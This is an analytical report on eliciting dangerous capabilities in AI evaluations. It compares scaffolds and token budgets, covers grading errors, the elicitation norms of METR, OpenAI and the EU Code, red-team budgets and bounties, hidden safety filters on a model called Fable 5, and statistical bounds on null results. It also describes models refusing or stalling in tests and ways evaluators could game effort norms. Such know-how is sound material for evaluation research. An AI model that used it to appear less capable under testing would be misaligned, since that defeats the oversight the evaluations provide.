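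METR made nearly the same change and found no clear improvement. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a very simple scaffold in which Opus 4.5 takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples. OpenAI's Codex beat another METR scaffold in only 14.5% of samples when both ran GPT-5. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

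One critic, who had missed these tests, complained in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that METR didn't run any models in Claude Code or Codex, and called METR's own set-up "almost certainly worse". This was a good objection in Popper's sense because it named a repair that somebody could try, but METR had already tried it and it hadn't worked.

The CORE-Bench team suggested two explanations for the large gain. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second explanation fits METR's result better, since METR tested the same model and found that Claude Code gave it no advantage over a simple loop. CORE-Agent probably lowered Opus 4.5's score, though differences between the tasks may also have mattered. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a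 person to check in from time to time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply.

A scaffold that helps one model may do little for another. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code. The gap is only four tasks, with one run in each scaffold, so it could be chance, but Opus 4.1 clearly didn't make the large gain that Opus 4.5 did.

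Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using results for 18 models on several benchmarks. Most scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark raised average accuracy above that of a general-purpose scaffold. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that let models debug their own work helped every model. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to do well elsewhere, and a different general-purpose scaffold would have produced different gains. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a scaffold that doubled one model's score would double another's. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to find a model's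 maximum ability.

### Repairs found by reading transcripts

Reading transcripts can turn a vague suspicion about a low score into a specific diagnosis. In AISI's 2025 study of hacking transcripts, one model repeatedly refused and called the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". AISI thought the model that repeatedly refused might have scored much higher without the refusals, but it didn't fix the faults and rerun the tests.

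The CORE-Bench team repaired its benchmark after Carlini noticed that the automatic marking rejected correct answers, sometimes over tiny rounding differences and sometimes because the question could be read in more than one way. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks and dropped a ninth, whose data was no longer online. The score rose from 78% to 95%. Correcting faulty tasks had similarly almost doubled average scores on τ-Bench Airline. The agents did nothing differently in either case, so these gains came from better measurement rather than better elicitation, but they show just as clearly that the original scores were too low.

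Grading errors are easy to miss while scores are low. The best agents scored about 20% on CORE-Bench when it was built, and its grading errors became obvious only after a strong agent had solved nearly all the other tasks. Evaluators testing for a dangerous skill have the same problem if no agent can yet do the task.

Fixing a scoring error doesn't always change the conclusion. METR read the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those answers and still found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

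### Whether waiting gains more

In an online debate about hidden capabilities, one participant argued that METR gained less from its scaffolding work than it would have from waiting six months for developers to improve their training. They took this as evidence that even the best scaffold from three years later wouldn't have drastically changed METR's results. The 2024 experiment fits the first part of this argument, since METR added 8 points and OpenAI's training added 26.

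This is a reasonable argument against expecting huge elicitation gains, but it doesn't make an old null result correct. If a threshold is five points above a model's score, an eight-point gain from better elicitation crosses it, however much the next model improves. The participant also conceded that developers had left a lot of potential unused, as was clear from models trained to reason at length.

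Other participants thought that poor elicitation caused many of the failures on tasks that developers had put less effort into, such as running a small shop or using a web browser by sight. In 2024, METR had raised a similar possibility about dangerous skills, suggesting that OpenAI had probably not trained its models for them and that easy improvements might therefore remain. A model may then score close to its best on ordinary programming but not on a dangerous task.

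### Knowledge questions

In these measurements, more effort did not consistently raise scores more on agentic tasks than on quizzes, though one might expect it to because small faults do more damage in long agentic tasks. More tokens helped about as much on Humanity's Last Exam as on FrontierMath, and they hardly helped on HealthBench.

Making several attempts helped most on the knowledge tests. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten separate attempts and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. The average rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three agentic tests.

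Some of these gains come from giving a model many guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was right, whether or not the model could have identified it. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

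Giving a model several guesses is realistic in hacking, because attackers can see whether they have got into a system. Someone given ten answers by a model about growing a pathogen may not find out that one is wrong until an experiment fails. Evaluators should therefore be more willing to discount a low score when it comes from a single attempt at hacking than when it comes from a single answer about biology. AISI suspects more generally that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics.

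### Which results get published

Nobody seems to have measured publication bias in this field, but it probably works in both directions. Researchers may be less likely to write up two weeks of scaffold work that gained nothing than a near doubling of the score on a famous benchmark. METR found no major improvement in its earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex on three other models, and it mentions those trials only briefly in its 2026 comparison. Readers who see mainly the successes will discount null results too heavily.

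Other gains stay private, because developers have commercial reasons not to advertise a higher score on a dangerous task and criminals don't publish their scaffolds. Published scores can also stay low when nobody is hiding anything. AISI, for example, kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because the strongest models did so well without the limit that AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons.

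Studies that apply the same changes to every model and test, and report all the results, are less open to this bias. McFadyen and colleagues did so, and published near-zero gains alongside large ones. Their results are probably a better guide to typical gains than Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench, which became known because Carlini's scaffold worked.

### When the prediction has come true

Discounting low scores has been right most often when evaluators could point to a specific limitation before anyone removed it, such as a token limit that stopped agents while they were still making progress, or a developer not yet having trained the model to act as an agent. On CORE-Bench, evaluators also had good reason to suspect the test, because Opus 4.5 had scored lower than Opus 4.1, an older and generally weaker model, in the same scaffold.

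The prediction that more effort would raise a low score has usually failed when a model already had a competent scaffold and had stopped improving long before its budget ran out, as Sonnet 4.5 had on The Last Ones. It can also fail when a model has not clearly levelled off. METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens for that reason, and its results barely improved. It was reasonable to suspect before that experiment that more effort might help, but continuing to suspect it afterwards required a new reason.

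Most of this evidence comes from hacking, software and mathematics, where a computer can easily mark the answers. AISI cautions that its hacking results may not carry over to other fields. On biological tasks, both the evaluators who discount low scores and the critics who object to this have far fewer experiments to support them.

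## Fixed norms for how much elicitation is enough

Evaluators who discount a low score need some rule for when to stop improving the test. One reply to the objection is to agree before the test on how much elicitation is adequate. If the model still fails after that much elicitation, the null result stands until someone shows a specific defect in the test, such as a browser that crashed in half of the failed runs. The possibility that somebody could build a better scaffold doesn't count as a defect.

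A fixed norm limits the discretion of both officials and developers. But agreeing on a norm doesn't raise a test's detection rate, because people can agree on one that is far too weak.

### METR's procedure

METR (2024) published the most detailed norm, as part of a protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously. METR wanted to avoid being overly conservative, so its guidelines aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. Evaluators need a development set of tasks, on which they find and fix faults, and a separate test set for the final score.

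The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue goals, and give it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the strongest.

They then run the model on the development set and sort its failures into three types:

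- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the model refuses, or it submits an answer without checking it even though it has plenty of tokens left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix that may cause trouble on other tasks. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for instance, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

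METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious. For failures caused by bad habits, it suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake keeps recurring in the same direction. If an agent always underestimates how hard its task is, training can probably correct that. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, METR would be more inclined to call the failure real.

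The evaluators repair the most important causes of failure and run the tasks again. They can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the five biggest causes and seen new types emerge. For a real failure, a serious attempt to fix it is enough, even if it doesn't succeed.

The evaluators then run the agent on the test set. If a spurious failure appears, they must fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. This prevents a developer from using a bug as evidence that its model is safe.

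A third party can then read the transcripts and check that every failed run has an explanation and that the failure is real or a tradeoff. The evaluators must also have had a good reason for not fixing it, for example that it never appeared on the development set or that they tried and failed to fix it there. METR also lists warning signs. If the model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor, and if the score drops significantly after the evaluators exclude or repeat runs, they may be gaming the test.

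Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to raise the score, which could refute the declaration and also tests the norm. If second teams raised 5 out of 20 accepted scores above the threshold, other scores accepted under the same norm would not deserve much trust.

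METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way, or tested whether the types of failure it described behave as it expected. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. But it warned that evaluators could still underestimate a model by missing an easily fixed weakness that never shows up as a specific failure, or overestimate it by treating a real failure as spurious.

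### Choosing the standard

The simplest norm is a checklist. A forum post called *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests giving the model a browser and a code interpreter, allowing many attempts where an attacker would have them, and reading transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. It lists further training on similar tasks as a bonus. A developer knows in advance what such a checklist requires, and a reviewer can easily see whether the developer did each item. Judging whether the developer did them well is much harder, because training on 50 badly chosen examples and training on 5,000 good ones both count as fine-tuning.

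Another approach, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), is for evaluations to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026), Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical hacking threshold.

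The 2025 version doesn't fully settle when a null result should be accepted. If a model stays below score levels that OpenAI chose beforehand, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. But the group also uses "holistic judgment", and OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI was restricting its own models, so this isn't the abuse that critics fear, but a regulator who adopted the same wording would have the discretion they object to.

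Evaluators who try to match an adversary also have to decide which adversary to match. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends setting a level of elicitation effort for each level of technical skill and registering those effort levels before the test. It also recommends giving the model hints about steps the attacker could do alone, which can change the result a lot. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but if a skilled hacker does ten of the steps, the agent completes the other ten 35% of the time. For an organised group, the paper suggests testing over several sessions with people dividing up the work.

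Evaluators may not be able to match the strongest adversaries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a government might train a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that evaluators can't obtain. The paper suggests lowering capability thresholds to allow for this.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds no clear point at which elicitation is enough, so it considers a norm of making more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality. It rejects this norm as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways, but leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. The concern about effort is reasonable, but matching one typical attacker seems too little when thousands of people may try, they can share what works, and only one has to succeed.

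The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets a higher standard. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and give the model tools and scaffolds like those its users will have. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so doing what other developers do isn't enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply in other ways with the underlying law, which the Commission can enforce from August 2026.

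The Code gives no number of tokens or scaffolds, but it says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to METR's month. Evaluators also need enough computation for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

The Code's glossary defines "non-state external threats", a term it uses when discussing attacks such as stealing a model's weights, as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It doesn't similarly define the people whose elicitation developers must match. Such a definition would make it much easier to show that a developer's elicitation had fallen short.

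Finally, evaluators could stop when further repairs bring little gain, for example when three in a row add almost nothing to the score. METR's rule about new types of failure is similar, but it doesn't include the size of the gains. A rule based on gains has the advantage that it uses evidence from the model itself, but it can fail badly if evaluators score only completed tasks. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, and each repair adds ten percentage points to this figure.

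| Repairs made | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% |

With ten attempts after each repair, the evaluators would probably see no successes until after the third repair. If they stopped after two repairs without a gain, they would miss an agent that was improving fast. Partial credit for completed steps would reveal the progress. A score can also level off in one scaffold and then jump in another, as Opus 4.5's did on CORE-Bench, so evaluators should try more than one scaffold before they conclude that more elicitation would add little.

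### A worked effort record

A reviewer can apply these ideas only if the evaluators record what they did. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends independent review of both the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs.

In an invented example, a developer is worried about a gang of three skilled hackers who have a month and $50,000. The developer and a reviewer agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds in 50% of attempts on a hacking test, which has 100 tasks with ten attempts at each. Three people working eight hours a day for 20 days put in 480 hours, so the norm for elicitation effort starts at that figure. Two teams test the same model and get the same score.

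| | Agreed norm | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-hours | at least 480 | 500 | 900 |
| Token limit per attempt | 50 million | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| Scaffolds tried | at least 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on hacking tasks | required | done | not done |
| Gains from the last three repairs | at most 5 points in total | 2, 1 and 0 points | 4, 6 and 7 points |
| Failed attempts that hit the token limit | must be reported | 28 | 310 |
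| Failed attempts where the model refused | must be reported | 7 | 62 |
| Score on the test set | threshold is 50% | 31% | 31% |

The reviewer should reject Team B's result, even though the team worked almost twice as long. Its gains were still growing when the team stopped, and it broke the rules on tokens, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The reviewer can also check whether these faults were large enough to matter by counting spurious failures as successes, as METR does. Of Team B's 690 failed attempts, 372 ended in a refusal or at the token limit. Counting these as successes raises the score from 31% to 68%, well above the threshold. Many of them might be real failures, but this test can't establish that.

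For Team A, the same adjustment adds only 35 successes and brings the score to 34.5%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points, so even the top of the range is below 50%. The reviewer reads a sample of transcripts, finds no mislabelled failures and accepts the result.

Suppose a critic then finds that a broken browser spoiled another 40 of Team A's attempts. Counting all 40 as successes raises the score to 38.5%, so the null result stands. If the browser had spoiled 180 attempts instead, the score could be as high as 52.5%, and Team A would have to fix the browser and rerun the test. If the critic says only that a better scaffold might exist, the reviewer can ask them to build one or name one to try.

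The gang may still be able to do more than the record shows. In AISI's hacking tests with the same token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so Team A's final 1,000 attempts might cost $10,000. The gang could spend its whole $50,000 on one target instead of 100. That would pay for more than 800 attempts at the highest price, or one very long attempt. A sensible reviewer would also ask Team A to repeat a few failed tasks with a much higher token limit. Ten attempts at 500 million tokens would cost up to $6,000 if prices scaled in proportion.

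Agentic tests can also be much cheaper than this. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. But the cost of a single run through a whole benchmark varied by a factor of about 10,000, depending on the benchmark, model, scaffold and token budget. Knowing only that evaluators met a norm for total budget therefore tells us little about how hard they tried.

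### When norms go out of date

METR's guidelines are already dated. They suggest GPT-4 as a reference model for checking the procedure, and as a judge that evaluators could train to recognise bad habits. METR's limit of 500,000 tokens per attempt was enough for its own 2024 experiment, but two years later, anyone who had made it a permanent rule would have been using a hundredth of the tokens AISI allowed for hacking tests.

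The EU avoids this problem by requiring whatever is state of the art at the time, but developers then can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and continuing guidance in between. Given how much token budgets grew between 2024 and 2026, most updates will probably have to come through the guidance.

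Setting elicitation budgets in money would help, because as tokens get cheaper, $1,000 buys more of them for attackers and evaluators alike. Improvements in scaffolds don't track token prices as closely, so the norm also needs a date after which evaluators must try the best scaffolds then available. A null result obtained under the old norm may still have some value after that date, but it shouldn't count as fresh evidence.

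Whoever controls updates to a norm could raise the requirement each time a model meets it. A fixed review date makes this harder, as does a rule that the old norm applies to tests already under way unless someone shows a specific defect in it.

### Box-ticking

A developer can also comply with a norm without achieving its purpose. Under METR's rule about the five biggest causes of failure, for example, the share of failures addressed depends on how evaluators group them. If the groups are broad, five causes might cover 80% of the failures. If evaluators divide the same failures into 50 equally common types, five cover only 10%. Either grouping could look reasonable, so the reviewer needs to know what share of the failures the evaluators addressed, as well as how many types.

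Staff-hours are also easy to inflate, as Team B shows. *Safety case template for frontier AI* counts audits of a company's internal quality management as only indirect evidence of adequate elicitation. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for reading transcripts and still miss that the company misread them.

Companies' frameworks often contain too little that can be checked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks,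 but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and vague commitments will make violations harder to prove.

Published details make it easier to hold companies to their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies report about their elicitation with what the EU's Code requires. For instance, it notes that Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a comparison can reveal a missing technique, but usually not a badly executed one. Finding bad execution requires transcripts, and if only the developer has them, the rule that "the result stands until someone shows a defect" unfairly favors the developer. At least independent reviewers need access, even if the transcripts are too dangerous to publish.

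### Models that anyone can modify

Fixed norms are weakest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People can easily remove such a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so evaluators should test it without them. Evaluators should also fine-tune it for the dangerous task, as OpenAI's framework suggests for models whose weights it plans to release. A month of this work might match one group's first month of work after release, but it can't match what many groups might do over several years.

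*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that researchers raised results on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, with methods that included tool use and step-by-step reasoning. METR's guidelines now treat both as basic elicitation. Anyone who had released an open-weight model based on the earlier scores could not have withdrawn it.

A norm can still set what a developer must do before release, and it is fair to judge whether the developer acted responsibly by that standard alone. But meeting the norm doesn't show that the model will remain safe. Under METR's declaration, evaluators therefore vouch separately for a safety margin, as well as for their elicitation. For open weights, that margin has to cover years of other people's work on the model, and evaluators can infer little about how large it should be from the staff-hours spent before release.

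### Hidden filters

A norm also has to require evaluators to establish which model they tested. Developers often put classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, between users and the model. If a classifier blocks a request or passes it to a weaker model, the resulting failure is little evidence of what the stronger model can do.

Outside evaluators had a lot of trouble testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as hacking and biology. In Anthropic's own applications, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so evaluators could easily blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got refusals for flagged prompts unless they had turned on the same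 fallback.

The testing company Vals AI reported two scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure is Fable 5's own score on the full test. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and hacking, the areas where wrongly concluding that a model lacks a capability would be most dangerous.

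Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. That may be reasonable for protecting the public, but it can ruin an agentic test. If a filter wrongly interrupts 5% of steps, it will interrupt about 64% of 20-step runs at least once. Repeating the runs won't help much if the filter reacts to the same step each time.

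Evaluators can count visible refusals, but some of Fable 5's safeguards altered answers without any notice to the user. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected because hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. Evaluators who don't know about a filter may reasonably classify its effects as real failures, and would then reach the wrong conclusion despite following METR's procedure correctly.

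An effort record should therefore state which model produced each answer and how many attempts a filter affected. For an inability argument, evaluators need to test the model without its filters, because the argument is about what the model could do if someone got past them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that such a score describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach, but that is a concern for customers choosing a product. A test with the filters on can instead support the argument that the safeguards work. If outside evaluators can test only the filtered version, they should report a failure as inconclusive.

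Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that companies pledge to disclose such interventions prominently, with third parties eventually checking that they do. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier for attackers to probe. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the technical details only to trusted evaluators. The EU's Code already requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

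## Red teams with a set budget and what their failures show

A norm for elicitation effort sets how hard evaluators should try, but they may not care whether they succeed. Another reply to the objection is to hire people who want the null result to be wrong. Evaluators give a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) a set amount of money, time and access to the model, and ask it to bring out the capability that the earlier test didn't find. Success overturns the null result, while evaluators count failure as evidence that similar attackers would fail too.

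Popper held that evidence supports a claim only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute that claim. A red team can make such an attempt by trying to elicit a capability the agent appears to lack, and the attempt ends when the money runs out. If the team fails, how strongly this suggests that the agent lacks the capability depends on who was on the team, how many times it tried, and whether it would have succeeded if the agent had the capability.

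### Matching the attacker

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer calls such a team a bounding adversary. A developer can't hire the terrorists or criminals it is worried about, so it uses a team at least as dangerous. Luck aside, if that team can't get the model to do something, the attackers shouldn't be able to either.

Clymer says checking the substitution means comparing labour and skill. His example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all the lone wolves who would try, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled.

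A reviewer should also compare access. A red team can have advantages over an outsider, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, and engineers who can explain its quirks. These can partly make up for having less time, since an attacker might spend months getting past safeguards that the team doesn't face. A team still can't match a government's private tools, so its results can put an upper bound on what only some attackers could achieve.

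Clymer compares the team with the whole pool of terrorists, which matters because the pool is more likely to succeed than any one group in it. Suppose 20 gangs each have an independent 5% chance of getting what they want from a model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A red team only as capable as one gang would probably fail, and its failure would be weak evidence about the danger from all 20.

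The comparison also goes out of date, because the machine-learning research community keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a team as able as that entire community, so he proposes repeating the test as public methods improve. The red team can read the same papers as the terrorists, so it stays ahead of them even though it never matches the research community. Repeating the test works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

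### Independent teams and bounties

Evaluators who report a low score are badly placed to overturn it, because they tend to repeat their own mistakes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists cases where other people got much higher scores. For example, a second team spent five weeks on elicitation for the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF and raised the reported score from 40% to 92%.

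Offering a prize can attract other teams. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that AI developers pay outsiders for finding safety problems, as software companies already do for bugs. It argued that with more outside scrutiny, someone would be more likely to verify or refute developers' claims about their systems.

Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which tried this for elicitation in March 2025 with a 48-hour hacking contest of 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its existing agents would solve about half. Four of the seven competing agents solved 19, but the gain from outside effort was smaller than this suggests. The challenges were easier than Palisade had thought, and the agent it had used to set the difficulty solved 14. One of the four that solved 19 was another Palisade entry, an off-the-shelf Claude Code with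 a prompt for hacking contests.

A second contest provides better evidence for using independent teams. An outside team's agent solved 20 of its 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade had not designed its software to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, the best observed score would have been 5 out of 62.

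Effort was hard to judge from the hours spent. In the first contest, one team spent about 500 developer-hours on its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 challenges.

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless we know who tried to win it. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. One start-up and three individuals volunteered uninvited. If all the agents had failed, a critic could fairly have said that the best hackers had not taken part. The organiser of a bounty should therefore publish how many teams entered, what they tried and for how long.

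Prizes also attract less effort the safer a model looks, which is when evaluators most want it. A team that gives itself a 5% chance of winning $50,000 should value the prize at $2,500, which pays for a few days of one skilled hacker's time. A flat fee avoids this problem but weakens the team's incentive to succeed, especially if the developer chose the team and might hire it again. It seems best to pay for the team's time and add a large bonus for success.

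The bonus gives the team a reason to exaggerate, so a referee should reproduce any success before the team collects. With that check in place, even a hostile team can't fake a working attack, so the developer has little to fear from one. A hostile team's failure also helps the developer, because it will impress a sceptic more if the team badly wanted to succeed.

### Setting the budget

The red team's budget should come from the threat model. For example, if evaluators think that up to five gangs of three skilled hackers might try, each with a month and $50,000, the red team should have at least their combined 15 person-months and $250,000. Fifteen people could work for one month, or five people for three months. The longer schedule is probably better if the team needs to train the model and learn from the results.

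As with any norm for elicitation effort, evaluators should settle these figures and a date for repeating the test before the team starts. They should also agree to repeat the test sooner if a major new method becomes public. The team's failure is weaker evidence of low capability if the team was still making rapid progress when the money ran out.

### What a run of failures rules out

If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

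upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If the success rate were any higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one success. But an attacker can usually try more than once, so the table shows how likely an attacker could still be to succeed at least once in 50 attempts with the same set-up.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success per attempt | Upper bound on an attacker's chance with 50 attempts |
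|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even after 60 failures in a row, an attacker who gets 50 tries could have as much as a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. That is the worst case at 95% confidence, not a forecast. Someone who began by thinking every success rate per try from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after 60 failures, put the attacker's chance at 45%, which is still far too high for a serious attack.

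More generally, a team needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make to put an upper limit of 5% on the attacker's chance of success. Automated attempts can be cheap. At the average of $10 that AISI paid for attempts at hacking tasks, 2,920 of them would cost about $29,000.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The evaluator names a success rate that would be dangerous and assumes the model reaches it until the results make that assumption untenable. The paper gives exact formulas for small numbers of trials, including cases where the model sometimes succeeds. It also gives exact formulas for the test's power, which is its chance of clearing a model whose success rate is below the dangerous one.

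Power matters because a strict test can deny clearance to a safe model. Suppose a success rate of 1% is dangerous and the model's true rate is 0.1%. If the evaluator requires 299 failures in 299 attempts, the model will succeed at least once, and so be denied clearance, 26% of the time. If the evaluator runs 473 attempts and allows at most one success, the confidence is the same and the model is cleared 92% of the time.

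Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also show how to stop an evaluation early. Normally an evaluator can't keep checking the results and stop when they look good, since this makes a false all-clear more likely. A sequential probability ratio test makes early stopping possible by setting two stopping points in advance. Suppose the question is whether a model succeeds 10% of the time or only 1%. Each failure is slightly more likely at 1%, so it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.9/0.99, or 0.91. Each success multiplies them by 10. If the evaluator stops once the odds have moved by a factor of 20 in either direction, 32 straight failures are enough to clear the model. A single success along the way raises the number of failures needed by about 24, and two early successes end the test in favor of the 10% rate.

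Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the capability is truly absent, this approach needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test that tolerates some successes. It can't lower the 299-trial minimum, because no shorter run of failures rules out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence.

Their paper also corrects for testing many capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the danger threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, so ruling out a 1% success rate for each capability takes 528 straight failures instead of 299. The paper also gives a less strict correction, due to Simes, that considers the results together.

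Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited null results were underpowered for the accompanying policy claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a more mixed picture in eight sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 responses. Detecting one that occurs once in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. Critics who call null results worthless are therefore wrong about common failures, though close to right about very rare ones.

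### What the count leaves out

These figures apply only to the set-up the team tested, so a hidden fault in the scaffold could account for every failure. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results from some environments can support a claim about others. They find that the number of tests required depends on the statistical distance between the environments, which nobody can calculate for a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

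Attempts may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 300 attempts fall into 12 groups of 25, and each group uses variations on the same plan. If the correlation within groups is a modest 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes makes the 300 attempts equivalent to only about 88 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to more than 3%. The correction is rough, but much more accurate than ignoring the groups.

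The problem is far worse for a human red team. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or at least with no shared information. By the formula above, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95%. An evaluator could hardly pay for 299 campaigns of 15 person-months each, so this kind of evidence needs to be assessed by some method other than counting failures.

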